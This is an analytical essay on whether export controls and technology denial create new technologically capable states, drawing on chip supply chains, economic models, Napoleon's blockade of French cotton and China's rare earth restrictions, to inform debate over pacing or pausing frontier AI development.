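# Does technology denial create new capable states? The historical evidence and what it means for an AI pause

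## Technology denial and the idea of a pause among a few states

Technology denial means that suppliers refuse to let a state buy, license or learn a technology. Governments have practised it with nuclear plants, computers, rocket engines and, most recently, the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI). In autumn 2026 it became part of an argument about whether the leading AI developers should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that the United States should slow frontier AI development while keeping its controls on chip exports to China. The reasoning, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, is that the US can safely slow down only if China does too. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, is the best-known proponent of the opposing view that tighter controls would only speed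 China towards self-reliance. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took an earlier essay by Amodei as proof that the US seeks "technological hegemony in AI".

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The milder proposal is usually called "pacing", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a set level of capability. A pause is the extreme case, in which developers may not build any such AI for a while. Either plan has to account for anyone who could continue alone. A frontier-capable state is one whose developers could train a leading AI model with resources the state controls or can reliably obtain. The current debate is almost entirely about two such states, the United States and China.

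The small-club premise is the assumption that an AI pause is workable because only a few states could break it. It is attractive partly because a small group has fewer pairs of states that must check each other's compliance. Two states form one pair, while five form ten. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about controls in general, arguing that the more widely an advanced technology has spread, the more parties have to take part for controls to work. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) draws on the economics of clubs, whose members share a benefit that they can withhold from outsiders. Such clubs become unstable when outsiders set up a rival one.

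A denial that backfires would damage the premise by adding a state whose agreement the others need. It would also weaken a means of pressure. Suppliers can threaten to cut off a state that depends on imported chips, but the threat loses its force once that state makes its own.

Some of the arithmetic behind pacing depends heavily on whether export controls strengthen China's chip industry. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's compute (the processing power for training and running AI models), and lists a failure of export controls among the objections. Rhodium Group estimated what that ratio might be in 2030. If the US strictly enforces its controls, it would have 17 times the compute available to Chinese firms if China's chip production grows weakly, and 5 times if it grows strongly. Under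 a more commercial policy, in which Chinese firms rent US compute through American cloud companies, the figures are 5 and 3. It is disputed whether strict controls turn weak growth into strong growth. If they do, the US would end the decade with the same fivefold lead it would have had under the commercial policy with weak Chinese growth.

### Export controls, the Entity List and CoCom

Suppliers can deny a technology to another state (the excluded state) by refusing to sell it, withholding a licence to manufacture it, keeping that state's engineers out of training courses, or forbidding their own staff to service a machine they have already delivered. Gallagher and colleagues sort past efforts by who refuses: a single government guarding a monopoly, an alliance strengthening its members against an adversary, or the holders of a dangerous technology agreeing on which seekers to turn away.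 They contrast these with a cooperative approach, in which states trade and develop the technology under agreed safeguards, which they judge to have been weaker on paper but more durable in practice.

Export controls, the main instrument of technology denial, are legal rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Officials may grant or refuse the licence, so the same rule can be a formality under one administration and close to an embargo under the next. American controls can also apply outside American territory, for example to a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American tools. A rule of November 2026 extends to Chinese developers who rent US compute in overseas data centres.

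The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods or technology. Because the list names specific recipients, one company can lose its suppliers while a competitor keeps buying, and statisticians have found this useful for comparing listed and unlisted companies. The department added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in May 2019. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers, and six other entities in Southeast Asia.

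The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) coordinated Western export controls on the communist states during the Cold War. It was not based on a treaty. Members agreed on common lists, each enforced them under its own law, and any member could ask the others for an exception. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, included Russia as a founding member. Any member can block a change to the Wassenaar lists, which Goswami gives as a reason new technologies are hard to add.

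### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI model is software, which is hard to stop at a border. Gallagher and colleagues expect denial to fail for technologies that are almost entirely software, but think it more feasible when a physical component comes from only a few sources. Chips are that component for AI. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

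Chip production begins with design, which takes skilled people and good software but no factory. Engineers use specialised software sold by a handful of firms to arrange tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Nvidia's work largely ends here, since it pays other companies to manufacture its chips.

In fabrication, a factory, or fab, builds many copies of the designed chip at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it and etch away the unwanted parts, then repeat this for the next layer. The whole process involves many hundreds of steps and takes months. Companies that run fabs for other firms' designs are called foundries; TSMC in Taiwan is the largest in the world and SMIC the largest in China. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (7, 5, 3). A smaller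 number means a denser chip, but the labels stopped matching any real dimension long ago.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips and 45 work, the yield is 75%. If only 15 work, the yield is 25%, and each good chip carries three times as much of the wafer's cost. Much of the skill that raises yield comes from running the production line for years and can't be shipped like equipment. A fab may therefore announce a working chip long before it can make that chip cheaply or in quantity.

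Lithography, the printing step, needs the most difficult machines. They project the pattern for one layer onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. The Dutch company ASML brought EUV to market and for years was its only supplier. A fab without EUV can still print quite fine patterns with DUV by splitting one layer into several exposures, but the extra steps add cost and more chances for error.

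AI chips also need fast memory. A processor that performs trillions of operations a second is idle most of the time unless data reaches it just as fast, so AI chips sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a separate industry, led by the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron. A last stage, advanced packaging, joins processor and memory on a common base. A country that makes good processors may still have few AI chips to install if it is short of memory or packaging, because its weakest stage limits how many it can produce without outside help.

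### What "denial backfires" can mean

When people say that denial spurs domestic development, they can mean three different results. The mildest is more effort: the excluded state spends more on the technology, its firms hire more researchers, or its buyers switch to domestic suppliers. This effort shows up quickly in budgets and patents and is easy to count, but the state may still fail to develop the technology. Gallagher and colleagues find that denial-based efforts against the spread of weapons slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and also spurred domestic development. Denial can both slow a programme and spur domestic development if engineers have to spend five years learning to make a part they could once have bought.

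A working product is a stronger result, because the excluded state now has its own reactor, rocket engine or chip that does the job. Yet the product may be a generation or two old, expensive, or available only in small numbers. It may also depend on a good deal of foreign equipment. For example, a state may call an AI chip domestic even though making it requires imported lithography machines, spare parts and memory.

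The strongest result is supply independence at the frontier. Supply independence means being able to keep producing if foreign suppliers cut off every input. A state can have it for simple technology, such as washing machine chips, but lack it entirely for the chips that train leading AI models.

This last result would most plainly put a new state beyond the reach of suppliers. But a state might become frontier-capable without matching the best foreign chip if it can make inferior chips in very large quantities, because a developer can make up for weaker chips by wiring together more of them and paying for the extra electricity. It might also get there through imports or rented compute that it can count on. Evidence about effort alone is much less relevant to whether denial creates new capable states.

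### Two clocks

Goswami points out that some suppliers want to keep a technology from a rival permanently, while others want to delay it, perhaps to get the rival to negotiate. If the rival's programme succeeds after fifteen years, denial has failed in the first case but may have worked in the second, so when a programme succeeds matters as much as whether it does.

Time to first product is the number of years from denial to the first working domestic version. Time to parity is the number of years from denial until the domestic version matches the best available abroad. An invented case shows how far apart they can lie. Suppliers refuse a state a computer with a performance of 10 units. Six years later its engineers switch on their own 10-unit machine, so the time to first product is six years. Foreign performance has meanwhile doubled every two years and stands at 80. If the domestic machines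 also double every two years from then on, they stay at an eighth of foreign performance and parity never comes. If they double every eighteen months, the gap closes, but slowly:

10 × 2^((t − 6)/1.5) = 10 × 2^(t/2), which gives t = 24.

Parity arrives in year 24, eighteen years after the first product. Both intervals are harder to measure in real cases. Suppliers often tighten controls in stages, so the starting date is debatable, and a government may announce a "first product" that is really a prototype.

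### Judging denial against what would have happened anyway

Suppose that suppliers refuse a state rocket engines in 2000 and that the state flies its own engine in 2010. The refusal's effect depends on the counterfactual, meaning what the state would have done without it, and can't be inferred from the sequence alone. If the state had already funded an engine due to fly in 2010, the refusal changed nothing. If it would otherwise have imported engines until 2020, the refusal brought the domestic engine forward by ten years. If foreign help would have had the engine flying by 2006, the refusal delayed it by four years, even though the programme succeeded.

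Selection on success is the error of judging denial only by the states that overcame it. Suppose suppliers refuse a technology to twenty states, of which four build it anyway and sixteen give up. The four successes have museums, memoirs and official histories, and a reader who knows only those cases will conclude that denial always fails, when it failed in only one case in five. Goswami finds that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage, but this finding does not establish how often that happens. Comparing excluded states with others can also mislead, because suppliers tend to refuse the states that are already trying hardest. Excluded states may therefore build more simply because they were more ambitious to begin with.

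Difference-in-differences is a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar group that was not. Suppose a group of firms filed an average of 10 patents a year before the US put them on the Entity List and 16 afterwards, while similar unlisted firms went from 12 to 15. The estimated effect of the listing is (16 − 10) − (15 − 12) = 3 patents a year, and the other 3 would have been added anyway. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if they would have grown in parallel without the listing. Researchers usually check whether they did so in earlier years, but that check cannot rule out every problem. If a government gives the listed firms new subsidies in the same month, the estimate combines the effects of the subsidy and the denial. Unlisted firms may also increase their own research because they fear being listed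 next, which makes the measured effect too small.

Studies of this kind are good at detecting effort, because data on patents and research budgets exist for thousands of firms. They show much less about whether the country as a whole can make a frontier chip. Historical trade cut-offs are closer to an experiment on whole industries, because a war or an embargo closed a market for reasons that had little to do with an industry's prospects, but they involve simpler goods. Counts across countries include the states that gave up, so they can be used to estimate a success rate. However, the samples are small. Only a few dozen states have ever seriously explored nuclear weapons, so a handful of doubtful classifications can change the result.

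Case histories provide the dates needed to measure how long a state took to build its first product and to reach parity, and they can show which foreign parts a "national" programme kept using. What would have happened without the refusal is a matter of judgement, though documents can help, such as a budget that a cabinet approved beforehand. Theory can identify the conditions under which a protected industry should catch up or fall behind, but not how often those conditions hold. China's chip industry is the case most relevant to AI, but it has the shortest record. By December 2026, about seven and a half years had passed since the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which is long enough to observe first products but too short to rule out parity later.

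## Why denial could speed up or slow down a domestic industry

A refusal to sell can help the excluded state's producers by removing a competitor, or hurt them by removing a supplier. When the United States stops Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, Chinese chip designers lose their strongest rival for Chinese customers. When it stops toolmakers from selling to Chinese fabs, those fabs lose machines they need. The American controls of October 2022 did both, restricting advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment and prohibiting Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip facilities (International Center for Law & Economics, 2025).

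### How denial can speed an industry up

A buyer who can import the best foreign product has little reason to try a worse domestic one. Once the import is unavailable, the domestic producer wins that customer largely by default, and the sale brings in money to develop its next version. Economists call this the infant-industry argument and usually apply it to tariffs. A government that raises a tariff can choose an industry that seems likely to mature and keep importing the machines that industry needs. An excluded state is instead protected in whichever industries foreign suppliers refuse to sell to it, sometimes including ones where it has no real chance of success.

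Sales also give a producer practice, which lowers its costs. A common rule of thumb is that a product's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output to date doubles. If the figure is 20% and a fab's total output grows from 10,000 wafers to 80,000, output has doubled three times and the unit cost has fallen to 0.8³, or about half, of what it was. The foreign leader is also learning, so practice narrows the gap only if the domestic producer's total output doubles more often than the leader's. Domestic users can also help each other. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a home alternative that becomes more productive as more domestic firms use it.

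Denial may also change what researchers work on. In the economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, inventors work on what is most profitable, and an input's scarcity affects their profits in two ways. It raises the input's price, which makes inventions that get more out of each unit more valuable, but it also shrinks the market for those inventions. The price effect is stronger when firms can't easily use something else instead, so inventors focus on the scarce input. If firms can easily switch, inventors focus on the abundant substitute, and denial could draw researchers away from the denied technology.

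For AI, research directed at scarce compute can mean making more chips or training good models with fewer of them. A January 2025 Brookings article, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), argued that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress because engineers had to learn to use limited compute more efficiently. Such progress reduces the number of chips a state needs, though it doesn't give the state a chip industry. Firms also differ in how they respond. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese importers hit by a 2007 US rule patented more across many technologies, while their domestic suppliers patented more mainly in the restricted ones.

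Denial can also change domestic politics. A ministry that wants a domestic chip industry may get little help from a cloud company that wants the best chips this year. While imports are available, the company has good reasons to resist. Denial removes this conflict because the company then needs domestic chips too. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes something similar in China, where controls aligned groups that had been less committed to reducing their reliance on American technology. It also notes that China had long pursued "indigenous innovation", so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

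### How denial can slow it down

Denial slows an industry most directly by cutting off inputs and machines. An engineer who could have bought an instrument has to build one first or use a worse one. Chipmaking is especially vulnerable because a fab that can't do one of the required steps can't produce working chips. Buying elsewhere may not solve the problem. In the Chinese case that Liu and colleagues studied, imports from other countries did not make up for the lost American ones.

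Losing foreign collaborators can set back a domestic industry even if it keeps its foreign machines. A toolmaker's field engineers install its equipment, tune it and bring fixes they worked out at other customers' plants. If they leave, the fab has to rediscover what they knew. Training courses and joint research are hard to replace for the same reason.

Firms also lose revenue. A phone maker that can't get good chips sells fewer phones abroad, so it has less money to design its own chips. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that US controls shrank listed Chinese firms but did not, on average, put them out of business. A government can replace the lost sales with subsidies, but that uses public money, and foreign customers would have been harder to please.

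An excluded state's largest cost is probably duplication. The world's chip industry spreads the cost of each specialised tool over many countries' demand, whereas the excluded state has to spread it over its own. It must also succeed at every stage of the supply chain. If, for illustration, the chain had ten stages and the state had an independent 90% chance of mastering each within a decade, it would have only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of mastering all ten. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) says that restricting AI chips strengthens China's economic incentive to build a supply chain free of American control, but that building one would be "incredibly challenging".

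### How strict should a supplier be?

If denial can either speed up or slow down a domestic industry, a supplier might do better by stopping short of a complete refusal. *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (Jiho Yoon et al., 2026) examines this using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. According to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), overly strict controls can backfire by accelerating innovation in the rival state, while overly lenient ones allow persistent circumvention. In the model, the most effective controls combine carefully calibrated enforcement with compliance costs that the supplier's own firms can manage.

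A much simpler invented example shows how controls that are too lax or too strict can both fail. A state values a full supply of chips at 100 a year, and for 60 a year it could build an industry that replaces all foreign chips. If smuggling and loopholes let in chips worth 90, building would gain the state only 10, so it doesn't build, but it already has most of the chips it wants. If strict controls let in only 20, building would gain it 80, so it builds and ends up fully supplied. If 50 gets in, building would gain it 50, which is less than the cost, so it makes do with half of what it wants. A supplier trying to minimise the state's supply would let in just over 40, because above that level building costs more than it gains.

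It would be hard to set a real policy this precisely. The supplier would have to know how much it would cost the other state to build its own industry, and a government that values independence for its own sake may build at a loss. The example also ignores how long building takes. A supplier that cares only about the next five years might reasonably choose the strictest controls, even if they are sure to produce a new industry in ten years.

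The effect of denial also depends on whether other suppliers can replace the one that is cut off. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) was inspired by Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. In the model, one dominant supplier sells to two manufacturers. Two less advanced firms could enter the market but normally stay out because the dominant supplier can undercut them. When the dominant supplier's government temporarily bans sales to one of the manufacturers, that manufacturer gains by adapting its production to an inferior material, and an outside firm upgrades to provide it. Both have already made these investments when the ban ends, so the dominant supplier has to compete for a customer it used to have to itself. To prevent this, its government must keep out almost every potential entrant, for instance by persuading other governments to join the ban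 and compensating them for lost business.

Park assumes that the outsiders are already good enough to be worth upgrading and that their investment takes effect immediately. Both assumptions are more plausible for a chemical than for an EUV machine. The new suppliers also don't have to be in the excluded state. Long (2025) estimates in *Decoupling Risks* that a complete break with China would cost American chip firms about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would together gain about $62 billion, and mainland Chinese firms only about $9 billion. If those third countries keep selling, the excluded state mostly replaces one foreign supplier with another, and its own industry gets much less protection.

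### Using leverage gives others a reason to escape it

Clayton and colleagues study coercion, in which a dominant power (the hegemon) threatens to cut off supplies unless foreign firms do what it wants. Their model has three stages. Governments first set policies for their own firms, such as subsidies for a home alternative or limits on using the hegemon's product. The hegemon then makes its demands. Finally, firms accept or refuse, and production takes place. A firm accepts only if

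value with access − cost of the demands ≥ value without access.

The hegemon's power is therefore the difference between what a country's firms earn with access to its product and what they could earn without it. Suppose they earn 100 with access and could earn 60 without it. The hegemon can demand up to 40, and if it demands the full amount, the firms are left with 60 however good its product is. Their government can improve their position only by raising what they could earn without access.

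In the basic version of the model, this reasoning leads every government to subsidise the home alternative and ban the hegemon's product completely. The hegemon then has no power left, and every country is worse off than it would have been without coercion. Clayton and colleagues regard complete separation as an extreme result, but they expect countries to tend to move in that direction more generally. The hegemon can do better by credibly limiting its own demands. If it promised to take only 10 of the 100, the firms would keep 90, their government would have much less reason to break away, and the hegemon would get 10 instead of nothing.

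In the basic model, which is about financial services, governments have to act before a cut-off because they can't build a financial system quickly afterwards. If the same holds for chips, some states will react to the possibility of denial before anyone has denied them anything. A study that counts only from the day of denial will miss that effort.

A coerced state can keep its supplies by giving in, but a state that is denied them unconditionally can only improve its position without the supplier. It should therefore have a stronger incentive to build its own industry. Liu and colleagues suggest that the resulting innovation may weaken the supplier's leverage and give both sides more reason to separate.

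### Fixed and moving thresholds

If the effects that speed up a domestic industry outweigh those that slow it down, how much this matters depends on what the excluded state is trying to reach. In this illustrative example, the frontier's performance doubles every 24 months. The excluded state starts three doublings behind, at an eighth of the frontier. Its performance would also double every 24 months without denial, but doubles every 18 months with it. The table sets the state's starting performance at 1.

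| Years after denial | Frontier | State if denied | State if not denied | Denied state as a share of the frontier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 13% |
| 4.5 | 38 | 8 | 4.8 | 21% |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 25% |
| 12 | 512 | 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 18 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 512 | 100% |

The denied state reaches today's frontier level of 8 after 4.5 years (three doublings of 18 months) instead of six years. By then the frontier is at 38. As in the earlier computer example, the denied state takes six years at these rates to close the gap by one doubling, so closing a gap of three doublings takes 18 years.

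The standard for a first nuclear weapon is nearly fixed. A state that can build a 1940s design has a nuclear weapon, even if other states have far better ones. The standard for leading chips keeps rising, because buyers compare them with the best chips on sale that year. If denial sped up domestic work equally in both fields, it could therefore bring forward a first weapon and still leave a chip industry behind for a generation.

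The example leaves out the initial damage. Suppose that losing foreign machines stops all progress for two years, after which the state doubles every 18 months, as in the example. It then reaches the fixed threshold after 6.5 years, later than it would have without denial. During the standstill the gap grows to four doublings, so parity takes 26 years. In this example, any standstill longer than 18 months delays the state in reaching the fixed threshold, even though its industry grows faster afterwards.

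Denial might also slow the frontier by reducing the leading firms' sales. If the frontier doubled every 30 months instead of every 24, the excluded state in the original example would catch up in a little over 11 years. Long expects lower revenue to reduce American chipmakers' research spending. So far, evidence that investment has fallen is limited. Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that American suppliers affected by controls lost revenue and profits but that their capital spending stayed stable.

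AI has both kinds of threshold. The threshold for training the world's best model keeps moving, while the threshold for a particular dangerous ability is fixed, and the compute needed to reach it falls as developers find more efficient methods. If the compute required started at 8 in the example and halved every two years, the denied state would have enough after about 2.6 years, and the state without denial after 3. If the leaders paused at today's level, the moving threshold would become fixed, and the denied state would need 4.5 years to catch up with them instead of 18.

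The International Center for Law & Economics argues that whether denial is worth its risks also depends largely on how soon transformative AI arrives. If it takes a decade or more, rather than two or three years, China might become self-sufficient in chips first, and the controls would have hastened that.

### When each effect should be stronger

Denial is more likely to speed up a domestic industry if the home market is large, because producers can spread the cost of a fab or a new tool over more sales and get more practice. Producers in a small state get the same protection from foreign competition, but they may never sell enough to benefit from it unless they can export or their state joins with other excluded states.

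Goswami expects states with strong research and engineering to overcome denial more often, and Park's outside firms likewise need a minimum level of technology before anyone will invest in them. But a skilled state may already be doing all it can, in which case denial adds little to its motivation and still takes away its inputs. Denial should therefore speed up development most in a state that could build the technology but has preferred to buy it. In a state without the skills, denial should mostly slow development.

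When there are many independent suppliers, a refusal by one of them does little to speed up or slow down a domestic industry. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of an input. Controlling 95% gives it much more power than controlling 85%, because the extra 10% available elsewhere can be enough for a medium-sized economy to hold out. Denial by a country with near-complete control does the most damage at first, but it also creates the best-protected home market and the strongest reason to build. Whether the damage lasts depends on how hard the missing input is to reproduce and whether the state needs it at all. Mark Dallas, writing for the Wilson Center, points out that American chokepoints in chip production work only if the supply chain is linear and the final product is necessary for China's goals. If engineers can redesign the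 product around the missing part, control over that part gives much less power.

Rapid progress at the frontier has two opposing effects on denial. Goswami argues that it limits denial, since technology spreads within a few years and control lists go out of date. This is a good argument about access to older technology. But rapid progress also helps the supplier stay ahead, because the excluded state has to improve faster than an industry that is itself improving quickly. If the frontier in the example doubled every 18 months as well, the denied state would still reach today's level in 4.5 years, but it would never catch up with the frontier.

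## Trade cut-offs as natural experiments: French cotton and rare earths

Theory doesn't settle whether losing a competitor or losing a supplier matters more. Two historical cut-offs help to separate these effects, because each hit some places or industries harder than others. In 1806 Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe, which protected some French cotton spinners from competing British yarn much more than others. In 2010 China cut its exports of rare earths, metals that some industries need as an input far more than others do. Economists have studied both episodes with versions of difference-in-differences.

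### How a war protected some French spinners

In the late 18th century, British inventors built machines that spun many cotton threads at once. France adopted them slowly. In 1790 it had about 900 spinning jennies, an early type, while Britain had 18,000. When the blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

Napoleon wanted to weaken Britain by closing its export markets. He had no particular wish to help French cotton mills and disliked their dependence on imported raw cotton, so he wasn't choosing to protect an industry he expected to succeed.

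Napoleon's troops guarded the French coast well, but he couldn't control every port in Europe. British merchants smuggled goods through Heligoland and Gothenburg in the north and through Gibraltar and Malta in the south. Napoleon closed the northern routes whenever he could spare enough soldiers, while an uprising in Spain in 1808 opened an overland route into southern France. British exports to northern Europe fell to about a third of their peak, and those to the Mediterranean quadrupled. Yarn that used to cross the Channel now reached northern France by a long and expensive detour, while trade routes in the south changed much less.

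The economist Réka Juhász used these detours to measure protection. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the better-protected regions expanded mechanised spinning more. She traced the routes from ship movements in a shipping newspaper and counted each kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land, since ships were cheaper than carts. The average distance from London, measured this way, rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She then compared 88 French departments (administrative districts) in 1803 and 1812. Juhász's 2015 draft of the article estimates the relationship as

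spindles per 1,000 inhabitants = the department's usual level + the change common to all departments + 33.1 × ln(distance from London).

Spindles are the rods onto which the machines twist the thread, so their number measures capacity. If one department's distance from London doubled while another's stayed the same, then by the formula the first would have gained about 23 more spindles per 1,000 inhabitants than the second (33.1 × ln 2). Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of protection added about as much capacity as the average department had in 1812.

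Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain, show no similar pattern, and neither does cotton spinning between 1794 and 1803 once Juhász allows for how close each department was to large towns. But comparing departments with one another can make relocation look like growth. If northern mills took customers from southern French ones, the north would pull ahead without any gain for France. Mills near the Spanish border did go bankrupt, although some local officials blamed foreign yarn. Relocation can't be the full explanation, because capacity across the French Empire rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. It is harder to say how much of that increase the blockade caused.

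### Lasting production without parity

The old trade routes reopened after the war, but the regional advantage in cotton spinning lasted. Juhász estimates that each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Departments with more spindles in 1812 also had more productive mills in 1840. These long-run figures are less certain than the wartime ones because they rest on fewer departments and a statistically weaker link between the blockade and capacity in 1812. The protected regions also had higher industrial output per head in 1860, but this advantage was no longer detectable by 1896.

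France as a whole went from being a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter, and cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports by 1828, but it still didn't catch up with Britain. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016), an economic history blogger's response to the study, cites estimates that a French cotton spinner in the late 1850s produced about 40% as much as a British one. British spinners had reached roughly the same output in 1830. French yarn and cloth cost about 25% more than British, even though French wages were more than a third lower.

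Half a century after the blockade began, France had a large cotton industry that was nearly 30 years behind Britain's. France had protected the industry throughout, banning British textiles until 1860. Pseudoerasmus suspects that this long protection helped keep French mills backward. Juhász replied that it is hard to see how France would have moved into factory production so early without it. Both could be right, since a policy can create an industry and then remove its reasons to improve.

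### The machines got through

Under Napoleon's blockade, the French government kept out goods that British merchants were trying hard to sell, so the blockade wasn't technology denial. Britain did deny technology, by banning the emigration of skilled workers and, until 1843, the export of spinning machinery.

That ban was widely evaded. Industrial spies obtained British machines, and the French royal government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers in machine building. An entrepreneur in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain to build a single mill. The machines were simple. The original jenny cost about seven times a spinner's weekly wage, and most French mills probably still powered their machines by hand during the war. Raw cotton also kept arriving, though at a much higher price. Spinners had the most trouble importing the skill that comes from years of running the machines.

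French spinners therefore already had access to machines, some expert help and raw material when the blockade gave them customers. Britain's ban on machinery exports had not produced a comparable boom by itself. No group was unaffected by the ban, so its effect can't be measured by comparison, but Juhász counts it among the obstacles to French adoption of the machines. She also warns that protection can be a very blunt tool where the underlying conditions for an industry are missing.

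### How industries responded to the 2010 rare earth cuts

The rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in strong magnets, catalysts, lasers and batteries. In many of these uses, nothing else works as well. By 2009 China mined 98% of the world's supply.

In July 2010 China cut its rare earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats in disputed waters, and reports soon followed that China had stopped shipments to Japan. World prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the element. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization and won in 2014. China removed the quotas the following year.

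Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied manufacturers that use rare earths. They scored each industry's exposure by adding up the amounts of each element it needed, directly or through its suppliers, weighted by how hard that element is to replace. An industry that uses dysprosium, which has few good substitutes, is therefore more exposed than one that uses the same amount of samarium, which is easier to replace. They then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010, using data from the 50 largest economies. They used a language model to identify patents that described ways to use rare earths more efficiently or avoid them.

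Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4% more such patents after the cuts. One South Korean firm, for example, patented a position sensor without rare earth magnets, citing their rising cost. Exports from the more exposed industries also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3% in total by 2018. The export effect was clearest in Europe and Japan, while the estimate for the United States was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Chinese industries, which still had plentiful rare earths, showed no clear increase in patents or exports.

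These results compare industries with one another, so they don't show that any industry did better than it would have without the cuts. To estimate the overall cost, Alfaro and colleagues used a model of world trade. When technology in the model stays fixed, restricting exports brings China large gains and other countries large losses. When firms can redirect their research, the losses outside China almost disappear. The redirected research reduced the need for rare earths rather than increasing their supply.

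New production was slow to appear. The Australian company Lynas began refining in Malaysia in 2013, but the Malaysian government had approved the plant in 2007, before the crisis. In California, the Mountain Pass mine reopened, then shut when its owner went bankrupt. It restarted in 2018 under a new company, MP Materials, with a Chinese mining firm holding a minority stake. Both projects produced less than planned. Prices had fallen from their 2011 peak, and the surge in patents ended after China lifted its quotas. In Park's model of a temporary ban, an outside supplier stays in business once it has invested, but Mountain Pass shows that cheap supply from the old monopolist can drive such a supplier out.

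### Dependence in 2025 and 2026

China tested this dependence again in April 2025, when it introduced controls on seven heavier rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply. According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, some carmakers had to cut production or even close plants for a time. China later granted licences and exports recovered, but magnets made elsewhere still cost considerably more.

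Mining had spread by then. In 2025 China mined 270,000 tonnes, the United States 51,000 and Australia 29,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. Refining, which separates chemically similar elements, changed far less. The trade publication Enlit reports that the leading supplier's share of refining fell from more than 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025. A country can therefore mine its own ore and still rely on China for the usable material.

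The United States has made uneven progress in reducing its reliance on imports. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) estimates that the country imported more than 95% of the rare earth compounds and metals it used in 2021, 53% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. For heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, the figure was 100% in all three years. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) reports that at least five American companies were developing large-scale refining in 2025, but none had sustained commercial production.

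The latest controls have set off a bigger response than those of 2010. Governments' financial commitments to critical minerals more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion. According to a Reuters analysis of IEA data, *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much*, the United States could meet about 95% of its own demand for the main magnet rare earths by 2030 on current plans, while China would still supply about 60% of world demand. These projections assume that companies finish their projects on time despite a shortage of skilled workers and difficulty finding equipment outside China, and they exclude most heavy rare earths.

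China has also begun to target the means of producing rare earths. Its October 2025 rules covered manufacturing tools, technical information and help from Chinese nationals, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank (IFP, 2025). China suspended those rules a month later and has extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). In June 2026, however, it put MP Materials and nine other American companies on its export control list, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute (BOFIT, 2026). New refineries may therefore lack some of the Chinese equipment and expertise that would make them quicker to build.

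### How far cotton and minerals resemble chips

Chinese chip designers who no longer have to compete with Nvidia are in a similar position to the spinners of northern France. The French case suggests that protected sales can build an industry within a decade, and that the industry may survive for generations.

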